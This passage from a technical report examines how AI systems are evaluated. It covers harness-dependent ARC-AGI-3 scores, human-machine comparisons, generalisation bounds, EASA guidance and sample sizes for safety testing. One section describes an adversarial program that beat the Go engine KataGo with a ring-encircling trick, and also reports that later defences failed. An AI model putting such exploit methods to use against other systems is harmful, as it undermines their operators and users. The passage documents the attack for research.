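When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, no leading model scored more than 0.5%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, which is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

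| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses a long history to make it fit. OpenAI had found a similar effect with its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with these two features switched on. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra suggest the same effect.

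There are reasonable arguments for each harness. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and believes that a truly general system should cope with it. The provider's harness seems fairer for comparisons with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. With that harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. The worst option is to compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW found that many reports had compared Astra's 99.9%, from the provider's harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the standard one, and admitted that its own launch coverage had done the same.

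By this measure, a machine can now learn an unfamiliar game from less experience than a typical person needs. But *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the measure counts only actions in the game, so a model can do any amount of computation between moves without lowering its score. Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, while a human tester cost about $13 per game attempted. ARC Prize also cautions that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

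### What does "one example" mean?

People who consider human learning far superior usually count only the examples of the new task. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while developers train driverless cars on millions of miles. Their opponents reply that the teenager has already spent about 17 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, and has a brain shaped by evolution. On this view, the driving lessons are only the last stage of a long training, like the few examples in the prompt of a pretrained model.

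Dubey's experiment supports the reply, since people lost most of their speed when they could no longer use what they knew. The reply explains the gap, but the gap still exists. Nobody has yet given a general learning program the equivalent of 17 years of ordinary experience and then taught it to drive in thirty hours.

Children's extra sensory data may help them learn language from fewer words than models need, but this is disputed, and the evidence that it accounts for the gap is weak. A child hears words while looking at and handling the things they refer to, so a count of words leaves out most of what the child takes in. But blind children miss nearly all the visual part of this and still learn to speak fluently, and in the 2024 BabyLM round no entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models.

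Even the number of examples can be misleading, because a label can carry much more information than a category's name. Malaviya, Sucholutsky and colleagues, in *Can Humans Do Less-Than-One-Shot Learning?*, showed 70 adults two stick-figure dinosaurs and asked them to sort others into three species. Participants given the same information agreed with each other 68% of the time, compared with 33% for random answers, so they had evidently learned something about three categories from two examples. But the label on each example gave the percentage of its descent from each species. How much of this information a learner can use depends on what the learner already knows, and the participants could use it only because they already understood percentages and ancestry.

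### What a fair comparison must match

In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone proposed rules for "species-fair" comparisons. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) summarises them as placing human-like limits on machines, placing machine-like limits on people, and adapting the task to each. Firestone's reason was that a poor score can come from the test conditions rather than a lack of ability. GPT-6 Astra's two scores illustrate this.

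Qiu and Leong applied these rules to 24 children aged five to seven and a neural network. Both saw six pairs of pictures for each invented category, with one, three or all six pairs labelled, and then sorted new pictures. Neither was better overall. When one pair was labelled and the pictures were easy to compare, the children sorted 100% correctly for categories defined by shape, and the network 53%. For categories defined by size, the children sorted 69% correctly and the network 91%.

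Even this careful design did not match everything. The children saw each pair for six seconds, whereas the network went through its training pictures 200 times. For pairs without labels, the network received a signal that the two objects belonged to the same category or to different ones, while the children heard only "Look at these!" Anyone comparing people with machines should therefore check at least these points:

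- **Prior experience.** Neither side should have practised the test itself. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for an earlier ARC test without being told it, which suggests that similar puzzles were in its training data.
- **Instructions.** Both sides should know the same about the goal and the scoring. In ARC-AGI-3, neither people nor models get an explanation of the rules.
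- **Time.** A study should report how long people had and how much computation the machine used, even if it can't make them equal.
- **Senses.** Both sides should be able to perceive the task. Human players see coloured pictures, while models in ARC-AGI-3 receive grids written out as text.
- **Test items.** Both sides should face the same items, and enough people should attempt them. Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 studies with human baselines in 2025 and found that many fell short of basic standards for such measurements.

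*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, determines how well models do on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation disagrees in its paper, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when given a hand-built harness, even though it still received the game as text. That success shows that the text format wasn't the only difficulty, but it doesn't show that the format was harmless in every game. On another game, the same model scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

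### Why a short exam can license a person

A British driving test lasts about 40 minutes. The examiner may see no snow, no child running into the road and no broken traffic light, yet a candidate who passes is allowed to drive where they might meet all three. The examiner can accept such a small sample because we know which abilities people tend to have together. Someone who notices cyclists on a sunny morning will almost certainly recognise one in the rain, because everyone who passes has human eyesight and years of experience with rain. There is also evidence from past drivers that people who pass usually go on to drive acceptably.

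A machine could perform identically in those 40 minutes without having the other abilities, so the examiner could infer less from its score than from a person's about how it would handle snow or broken traffic lights. This is the main argument against using exams designed for people to approve machines, and it applies equally to language models that pass medical exams.

In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues asked people and three well-known neural networks to recognise objects in pictures degraded in twelve ways, such as by adding noise or lowering contrast. People did better with nearly all kinds of degradation. Networks trained on one kind of distortion became better than people at that kind but remained very poor at others. For example, training on salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white dots) did not help with white noise, which looks like an even grain. The two look much alike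 to people, so an examiner who tested a network on one might wrongly assume that it could handle the other.

By 2021 the gap in accuracy had narrowed. Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 networks, some trained on much larger sets of images, and the best were more accurate than people on most of the sets of distorted images. But people and networks still tended to fail on different images. Comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed this, and a doctor checking a machine's work could easily miss mistakes that no colleague would make.

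The 2021 study also found that different networks made similar mistakes to each other. Examiners may therefore be able to learn which abilities tend to occur together in machines, as they have with people. This would take years of records on similar systems, and a new design could make some of the records useless.

### Superhuman programs that lost to amateurs

The board game Go provides a striking example of a system failing in an unfamiliar way. KataGo, a free Go program that learned by playing millions of games against itself, is far stronger than any human professional. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to find its weaknesses. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it played Go badly by ordinary standards.

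The attacking program let the Go program KataGo surround a small group of stones with a ring, then surrounded the ring. KataGo often failed to respond to the threat until it was too late to save the ring, a mistake that even a moderately skilled human player would avoid. People could learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, won 14 out of 15 games with it, without a computer's help during play.

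Ordinary tests would not have uncovered this weakness, since KataGo's results against professionals and other programs were excellent. It was also hard to correct. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences, including extra training on such positions and a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with variations of the same trick.

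The Go example is limited evidence about medical scans or driving. Wang and Gleave's program searched for a weakness over a huge number of games, whereas nobody designs a tumour to fool a scanner. If bad cases turn up only by chance, a weakness of this kind might never matter. The comparison is much closer where somebody might gain from making the system fail, as in fraud or war. The Go example still shows that a system can have very high average performance and a basic gap, and that an enormous amount of practice doesn't guarantee it has met every important situation.

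### Does it matter how a finished system learned?

A hospital choosing a scan-triage tool could reasonably ignore sample efficiency and judge the tool on how it performs now. If the tool misses at most 8% of cancers at that hospital, patients are no worse off because it needed 20,000 scans to learn what a trainee might learn from a few hundred. A system that needs many examples to learn can still perform excellently, as KataGo did in nearly all its games, and a program that learns from one example may learn the wrong thing.

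This reply is correct for common cases in stable conditions, where assessors can test the finished tool directly. It is weaker for rare cases, because both the training and test data contain few of them. The Omniglot results show that performance can fall steeply when background data is limited, and the unusual cancer in the example had only about 20 training scans. A radiologist who has read one good description of that cancer may recognise the next case, because the description builds on knowledge of anatomy that the tool doesn't have.

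The gap also matters when conditions change. If the fourth hospital buys a new scanner that makes bones look brighter, its radiologists will probably adjust within a day. The tool's parameters are fixed, so it can't adjust unless its developers retrain it, which may require many labelled scans from the new machine. Until then, the hospital must either stop using the tool or rely on it to read images unlike those it was trained on.

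A system that needs large amounts of data causes the longest delays when it has to be retrained. At the fourth hospital, the unusual cancer appears in about one in 10,000 scans. If the developers needed another 20 examples to correct a weakness, the hospital would have to collect about 200,000 scans, and it would need further cases to check that the correction had worked. A system built on a pretrained model might need fewer examples. A buyer can ask the developers how many examples they needed the last time they taught the system a new condition, and how long it took to find them.

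## What can be guaranteed from the training data?

The developers of the scan-triage tool can calculate its error on the 20,000 training scans exactly. If they could also prove that its error on new scans is at most a few points higher, they wouldn't need to keep any scans back for a test. Generalisation bounds, from statistical learning theory, are meant to supply that proof. They work for simple rules, but for large neural networks they are usually too weak to be useful. A bound calculated from a separate test set is much stronger.

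### The two tolerances

In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA writes a bound in this form:

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

G is the size of the generalisation gap. The gap tolerance, ε, is the largest gap the bound allows. The probability tolerance, δ, is the chance that the bound fails. If ε and δ are both 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the error in use is within 5 percentage points of the training error.

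That 95% refers to the chance of collecting a training set for which the limit holds, not to individual patients. If 100 companies each collected 20,000 scans from the same source and trained a tool on them, at most about 5 would have a gap above the limit, because they happened to collect an unusual set of scans. Those companies couldn't tell this from their training results.

Making δ smaller takes little extra data, because bounds usually depend on ln(1/δ), which rises only from about 3 to 14 when δ falls from 5% to one in a million. But halving ε takes roughly four times as much data.

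### The VC bound

If someone chooses a rule before looking at the data, its error on a random sample will probably be close to its true error, just as an opinion poll is usually close to the election result. Training removes this assurance, because the learning algorithm searches an enormous family of rules for one that does well on this particular sample, and some will do well by luck. To be safe, a bound on the true error has to hold for every rule in the family at once, so it gets weaker as the family grows.

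The family of rules that a neural network can represent is practically infinite. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis dealt with this by counting only the different ways the rules can label a given set of cases, so two networks that flag the same scans count as one. This gives a measure of a family's size called the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of cases for which the family can produce every possible combination of labels. For example, a straight line can divide three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, provided the points aren't in a row. No arrangement of four points allows this, so the VC dimension of straight lines is 3. Rules that add up k weighted measurements and flag any total above a threshold have a VC dimension of k + 1.

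EASA prints the bound as follows:

G < √[(d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm, which EASA writes as "log". The 2n appears because the proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. For the tool's 20,000 scans and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these limits:

| VC dimension d | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|
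| 10 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.83 |

A weighted sum of nine measurements has d = 10, so its error in use would probably be within 7 percentage points of its training error. With d = 10,000 the limit is 83 percentage points, which is useless because tossing a coin gives an error rate of 50%.

Real networks have VC dimensions far larger than those in this table. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy put the VC dimension of one small network, with fewer than half a million parameters, at about 26 million. Even for d = 1,000,000, the formula gives no limit with 20,000 scans, because the logarithm is negative. Limiting the gap to 0.05 at that d would take about 3.5 billion scans, 175,000 times as many as the developers have.

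The exact values depend on the version of the bound, because different proofs give different constants. A version in the textbook *Learning from Data*, by Yaser Abu-Mostafa and colleagues, gives 0.21 for d = 10 instead of 0.07. Anyone who submits a bound as evidence should therefore name the theorem it comes from.

For large networks, a bound that depends only on the type of network and the number of examples is too loose to be useful, even with better constants. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues took a standard set of photographs in ten categories, replaced the labels with random ones, and trained ordinary networks on them. The networks reached zero training error, but on new pictures with random labels they could do no better than guessing, which is wrong 90% of the time. The gap between training error and error on new pictures was therefore about 0.9. A bound of this kind has to cover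 that case, so it must be at least about 0.9 even when the labels are real and the network generalises well. A smaller bound has to take account of the particular network that training produced.

### PAC-Bayes and compression

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which refers to the two tolerances. A PAC-Bayes bound replaces the size of the whole family with a measure of how far training moved the network from a starting guess. Before looking at the data, the developers spread their bets over all possible networks (the prior). After training, they have a second distribution, concentrated on networks that do well (the posterior). A common version is:

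average gap < √[(KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the posterior differs from the prior. It is zero if training changed nothing, and it grows with the amount of information needed from the data to pick out good networks. A network with millions of parameters can therefore have a small bound if many similar settings work about equally well.

The bound assumes that the developers chose the prior without using the data on which they calculate the bound. It also applies to a randomised network, which draws new parameters from the posterior for each prediction, so a company that sells one fixed network would need a further argument to apply the bound to it. Dziugaite and Roy obtained one of the first useful results for a modern network this way in 2017. Their network sorted handwritten digits into two groups after training on 55,000 images. They proved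 an error rate of at most about 16%, while the measured rate on test images was about 3%.

Compression bounds rest on the idea that there can't be many networks with a short description. If developers can store the trained network in b bits, using a code and a length they fixed beforehand, there are at most 2ᵇ candidates, which gives:

true error − training error < √[(b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

The guarantee covers the compressed network, so the company would have to sell that version or show that the original behaves the same. Small data sets require extreme compression. To get a gap of 0.05 from 20,000 scans, the developers would have to fit the network into about 140 bits, roughly 17 characters of plain text. If they compressed it to 10 kilobytes, which would be remarkable for a network that reads medical scans, they would need about 11 million scans for the same gap.

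In 2022 Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and colleagues combined the two methods. They trained networks in a way that made them easy to compress and used a prior that favoured short descriptions. These are the highest error rates their bounds allowed on three standard sets of images:

| Images | Prior chosen without the training data | Prior chosen with part of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 11.6% | 1.4% |
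| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Researchers call these figures "non-vacuous" because they are all better than guessing. That is a low standard for a safety claim, since a proof that a classifier is wrong at most 93.5% of the time would not persuade anybody to use it. The figures in the right-hand column are much better, but the researchers obtained them by fitting the prior on some of the images and calculating the bound on the others. Those other images serve much the same purpose as a test set, so developers still have to hold data back to get the guarantee.

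Prior training can also help. The CIFAR-10 bound in the left-hand column fell from 58.2% to 35.1% when the starting network had already been trained on ImageNet.

### Bounds for language models

Large language models have far more parameters than these image classifiers, but they also train on far more data. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bounds for them. They proved that a model with 124 million parameters would be wrong in its top prediction for the next token at most 96.4% of the time. Random guessing among the roughly 50,000 possible tokens would be wrong more than 99.99% of the time.

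This result treated each document as one independent example. Later in 2024 the group counted individual tokens instead, which gave them far more examples and non-vacuous bounds for models as large as Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the proof uses a weaker assumption about how each token follows from the ones before it. The guarantee is also weaker, because it covers the model's error if the next token were redrawn in contexts from the training text, and doesn't directly cover new documents.

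In 2025 Finzi and colleagues found that these bounds tighten as models grow, if developers increase the training text in proportion. The number of parameters per token then stays the same, while the model's loss varies less from token to token and compressing the model introduces less error. This helps explain why larger models generalise better, but it is much less useful to a hospital, because predicting the next word of ordinary text is a different task from giving correct medical advice.

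### What the aviation regulator asks for

Objective LM-04 of EASA's concept paper (Issue 02, March 2024) reads: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." EASA concedes that for large models such as neural networks, these bounds are often too large unless the applicant has "an unreasonable amount of training data". It bases this on a 2020 report it wrote with Daedalean, which develops neural networks for aircraft. EASA does not rule out that applicants will be able to use sharper bounds in the foreseeable future.

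In a related objective, LM-14, EASA asks applicants to check the promised bounds against the test set. It expects both objectives to be harder to meet for systems that learn from unlabelled data, and gives this as one reason for restricting them, for now, to less critical functions. The concept paper is guidance for applicants, not yet a binding rule.

EASA expected further help from MLEAP, a two-year research project funded by the European Union and carried out by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) adds newer methods to EASA's earlier classification of generalisation bounds. It also lists misunderstanding the bounds among the significant pitfalls in practice, and warns that some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalisation.

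A norm measures the overall size of a network's parameters. Several bounds use norms on the theory that a network with smaller parameters is simpler and should have a smaller gap between its error on training data and its error on new data. In a study first released in 2019, Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 networks and compared over 40 measures. They found a negative correlation for many norm-based measures, meaning that networks with worse scores tended to generalise better. An applicant who chose between two networks by such a measure could therefore pick the worse one, even if the bound were valid, because correct upper limits on the networks' gaps need not rank the networks in the right order.

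One of the aviation examples in MLEAP, a collision-avoidance system for drones, is much easier to check. Its network has to reproduce a set of existing lookup tables. The tables are finite, so engineers can compare the network with every entry and need no statistics for those points. They would still have to consider what the network does between entries. No such table exists for medical scans or for most other tasks that people want learning systems to do.

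In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03 and invited comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI and advanced automation that doesn't need a person present. The announcement mentions no change to LM-04. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, applicants must still provide evidence of generalisation, though the post doesn't discuss what form it must take. Applicants therefore have no good reason yet to assume that EASA has dropped or relaxed the LM-04 objective.

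### A bound from a separate test set

Issue 02 also lets applicants meet LM-04 by calculating, during testing, a bound that doesn't depend on the model's complexity. EASA cites a 2018 paper by Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues for this method, but notes that the applicant needs a large test set in addition to the training set.

The reason it works is that the test scans had no influence on the tool. By the time anyone uses them, there is only one rule to consider, and it no longer matters how many others the learning algorithm could have chosen. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 then gives, with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

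true error < test error + √[ln(1/δ) / (2m)]

Here m is the number of independent test cases. For 2,000 scans and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 2.7 percentage points. The tool was wrong on 190 of its 2,000 test scans (10 missed cancers and 180 false alarms), which is 9.5%. Its true overall error in the same conditions is therefore probably below 12.2%. A margin of 5 points would require about 600 test scans, compared with the 3.5 billion training scans that the VC bound requires for a family with d = 1,000,000.

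The developers can calculate this margin before training, because it depends only on m and δ. That makes it convenient for LM-04, but it means LM-14 adds little, since a test set can't disprove a margin calculated from its own size. A second, independent test set would provide a real check, but would require more data.

The small margin also depends on using the test set once. If the developers scored 50 versions of the tool on the same 2,000 scans and kept the best, the bound would have to hold for all 50 at once. This adds ln 50 to ln(1/δ) and widens the margin to about 4.2 points. Because this increase is modest, a tuning set can be quite informative if the developers report how many versions they tried. If they altered the tool repeatedly in response to its test results, the number of versions they could have ended up with would be much harder to count.

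The fourth hospital's target is to miss no more than 8% of cancers, so it needs a bound on the miss rate rather than on overall error. The test included only 200 cancers. For a sample that size, Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of about 8.7 percentage points, so the true miss rate could be as high as 13.7%, well above the target. Methods designed for rare failures give a tighter limit, but 200 cancers still provide less information than 2,000 would.

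All the bounds in this section also assume no distribution shift. The token-based bounds for language models relax the requirement of independent examples, but still apply only to text from the same source. EASA therefore asks applicants to verify that their data are an independent sample from the right distribution. With unlimited scans from the three original hospitals, the developers could shrink every margin to almost zero, but this would not prove anything about the fourth hospital. If the tool's sensitivity fell by 10 points there, it would miss the hospital's target. But because only 1% of the scans show cancer, its overall error would still be about 10%, below the 12.2% limit, as long as its specificity stayed at 90%.

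## How many test cases are enough?

The scan-triage tool missed 10 of 200 cancers, or 5%, and the fourth hospital allows up to 8%. Hoeffding's formula gave an upper limit of 13.7% for the true miss rate, but the formula gives looser limits than necessary when failures are rare. In 1934, Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published a tighter method, now called the exact interval.

The upper end of the exact interval is the miss rate p at which a test on 200 cancers would produce 10 or fewer misses only 2.5% of the time:

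Σ C(200, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed from i = 0 to 10

C(200, i) is the number of ways to pick i cancers out of 200. The solution is p = 9.0%, which is above the target. The lower end is 2.4%, the rate at which 10 or more misses would be equally unlikely. A hospital that only worries about the upper end can put the whole 5% risk of error there. This lowers the limit to 8.3%, which is still above the target.

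The interval narrows slowly as the number of cancers grows:

| Misses | Cancers tested | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 5 | 100 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 10 | 200 | 2.4% to 9.0% |
| 20 | 400 | 3.1% to 7.6% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.5% |

With 20 misses in 400 cancers, the tool would pass. Extra healthy scans would not narrow any of these intervals. At the fourth hospital, where 1% of scans show cancer, collecting 400 cancers would take about 40,000 scans.

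Even 400 cancers may not be enough, because a good tool can fail the test by chance. To pass, it must miss no more than 21 of the 400. If its true miss rate is exactly 5%, it will miss more than that about 35% of the time. Giving it an 80% chance of passing takes about 580 cancers. A better tool can be tested on fewer. One with a true miss rate of 3% would have about an 85% chance of passing on 200 cancers, where the limit is 8 misses.

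### Small groups and repeated patients

The same calculation applies separately to each group the hospital cares about. The test included about 2 cases of the unusual cancer. Even if the tool caught both, the hospital would know almost nothing about its miss rate on that cancer, because the exact interval would run from 0% to 84%. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With ten groups, the chance that at least one of the ten intervals excludes the true value can be as high as 40%, so one bad result is a reason to collect more cases from that group before drawing conclusions.

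The exact interval also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 200 cancer scans came from 100 patients with two scans each. Statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of scans per patient and ρ measures how closely the results for one patient agree, from 0 (no more than for strangers) to 1 (always the same). If ρ is 0.5, the 200 scans are worth about 133 independent ones, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 9% to about 10%. If ρ is 1, they are worth 100, and the limit is 11.3%. With only 10 misses, nobody could estimate ρ well, so the safest option is to count each patient once. Software engineers have a similar problem when one failed run makes the next more likely to fail. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, deal with it by treating the chance of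 a second failure in a row as a separate unknown.

Assessors also need to know what kinds of failure occurred. The tool made 190 errors in its test, but a log of only that total could not show whether the tool had missed 10 cancers or 190. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studied records like this for a monitor that decides when a driverless car should intervene, and found that assessors who tried to use them cautiously could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

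### What medical statisticians recommend

For years, researchers who tested medical prediction models relied on a fixed minimum number of events (patients with the outcome the model predicts). Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, drew repeated samples from a large data set to see how sample size affected the measured performance of six published models. They recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. But a fixed minimum doesn't account for how close the result is to the required limit. The scan-triage test reaches the higher figure, with 200 cancers, and still can't settle whether the tool meets the 8% target.

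Current guidance replaces the fixed number with a calculation for each study. Under the method in Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, researchers decide how precisely they need to know each measure of performance, work out the sample size for each, and use the largest. One of the measures is O/E, the observed number of events divided by the number that the model predicted. If φ is the share of patients who have an event, and SE is the largest acceptable standard error of ln(O/E), the study needs

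N = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

patients. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a paper on predicting complications after surgery for ovarian cancer, applies the method to a planned model. Its target was a 95% interval for O/E with a width of 0.2, which corresponds to an SE of about 0.051. The last column follows from the other two:

| Patients with the outcome | Patients needed | Events among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 416 | 208 |
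| 20% | 1,538 | 308 |
| 2% | 18,839 | 377 |

The formula gives 385 patients for the first row, but measuring how well the model ranks patients by risk requires 416. From the first row to the last, the number of patients rises 45-fold, while the number of events less than doubles. Counting events, as the old rule does, is therefore right, but 100 events would be too few for any of these studies.

Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, also found sample sizes from simulation more reliable than rules of thumb. The model's complexity makes no difference, as with a bound from a separate test set, so the same approach suits both simple regressions and AI-based models, according to *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*. But the approach is mainly for models that output a probability. For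 a tool that either flags a scan or doesn't, the interval for the miss rate is a more direct guide.

### The rule of three

Sometimes a system has not failed at all. If its failure rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The upper limit after n trials without failure is therefore about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A tool that catches all 100 cancers in a test could still miss 3% of cancers in the long run.

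To show a miss rate of at most 8% on the unusual cancer, the tool would have to catch about 36 cases in a row. That cancer appears in one scan in 10,000, so the fourth hospital would need about 360,000 scans to find that many cases.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 0.0000000109 per mile. Dividing 3 by p gives about 275 million miles. The cars would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no more dangerous than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Waymo's cars had covered nearly 275 million miles by June 2026, but that distance is enough only if there are no deaths.

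Injury rates take less driving to test. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the formula requires only 3.9 million miles without one. But any large fleet will have some crashes, and showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes even more driving. If the cars caused 20% fewer deaths, Kalra and Paddock estimated that a test of 5 billion miles would have an even chance of demonstrating it, and one of 11 billion miles an 80% chance. For a 5% improvement, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles.

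*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises these larger estimates because they rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This hardly affects the 5-billion-mile result, where Kalra and Paddock's assumptions imply 43 deaths, but it is a serious problem for much safer cars. For cars with 90% fewer deaths, their approximation requires only about 31 million miles, while their exact formula requires 275 million even if nobody dies.

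### One failure in a billion hours

Such tests cannot practically show that a system meets aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, that would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with this failure rate would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. The test would therefore need about as many flight hours as 30 such fleets would fly in that time.

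*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines two apparent short cuts. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Early fixes help most, because frequent faults appear first, and each later fault takes longer to find. In one program analysed in the paper, engineers would have had to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and finding the last would have taken about 340,000 years.

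The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing also can't establish independence at the level required. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours, which is about 1,000 times as often as independence would imply. A century of testing would probably not reveal this. Combining several neural networks has the same problem, since Geirhos and colleagues found that different networks tend to make similar mistakes.

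Littlewood and Strigini reached the same result by another route. They showed that someone with no other information, after watching a system run for t hours without failure, should give it this probability of surviving another s hours:

t / (t + s)

A system that has run without failure in testing has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failure, so an even chance of a billion more hours requires a billion hours of testing. A good record on earlier projects gives limited assurance. If a development method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, a person who started with no opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give only 90%.

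Both papers concluded that testing before use can't establish such low rates. Butler and Finelli saw only two options, to relax the requirement or to give up measuring it by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, explained that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing is practical. They therefore denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, which some later writers had attributed to them. An ordinary test can easily check the hospital's 8% target.

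### Starting from a partial belief

Evidence from before the test, such as design checks, can reduce the testing needed. Bayesian inference uses that evidence to set a prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and then updates it with the test results. In this approach, "95% confidence" means a 95% probability that the system's failure rate is within the limit. In the rule of three, "95% confidence" means that a system over the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

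An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior distribution, and when failures are rare, its exact shape can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), developed by Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and colleagues, requires only beliefs the assessor can defend. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use two such beliefs in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The first is that, with confidence θ, the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal, ε. The second is that the failure rate can't be lower than some tiny value, because even perfect software can't prevent failures such as burst tyres.

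Many priors fit these two beliefs, and CBI uses whichever leads to the least confidence in the claim. To show that the failure rate is below some limit p after n miles without a failure, the worst prior puts θ exactly at the goal and all the remaining doubt at p. The confidence is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose a developer aims for cars 100 times safer than human drivers and is 90% confident of having succeeded. That is odds of 9 to 1 before any driving. To be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as people, the developer needs odds of 19 to 1. The road test therefore only has to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. If the developer starts only 10% confident, the odds must rise 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles without a death.

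The saving comes entirely from the prior confidence. By the same formula, a developer who was 95% confident before the test would not need to drive at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on simple safety monitors that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on how often similar verification has proved correct. That record may be discouraging, because Strigini (2025) observes in the slides *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses are "so often wrong" when they claim that accidents are sufficiently improbable.

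CBI partly protects against overconfidence. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim better than the engineering goal, and a death greatly increases the mileage required. After one death, Zhao and colleagues require 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of at most 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, even with 90% prior confidence. A common alternative, which treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand, requires 1.15 billion. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the worst prior for one question isn't the worst for another, so an assessor who reuses it for a different question may be too optimistic.

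Bishop and colleagues use CBI to plan a gradual launch. A small fleet drives first, and if it operates safely, that record supports a prediction of safe operation for a limited period, during which more cars can join. This exposes few people to danger while there is little evidence, but the cars still start driving before anyone has shown that they are safe enough in the long run.

### Counting near-misses

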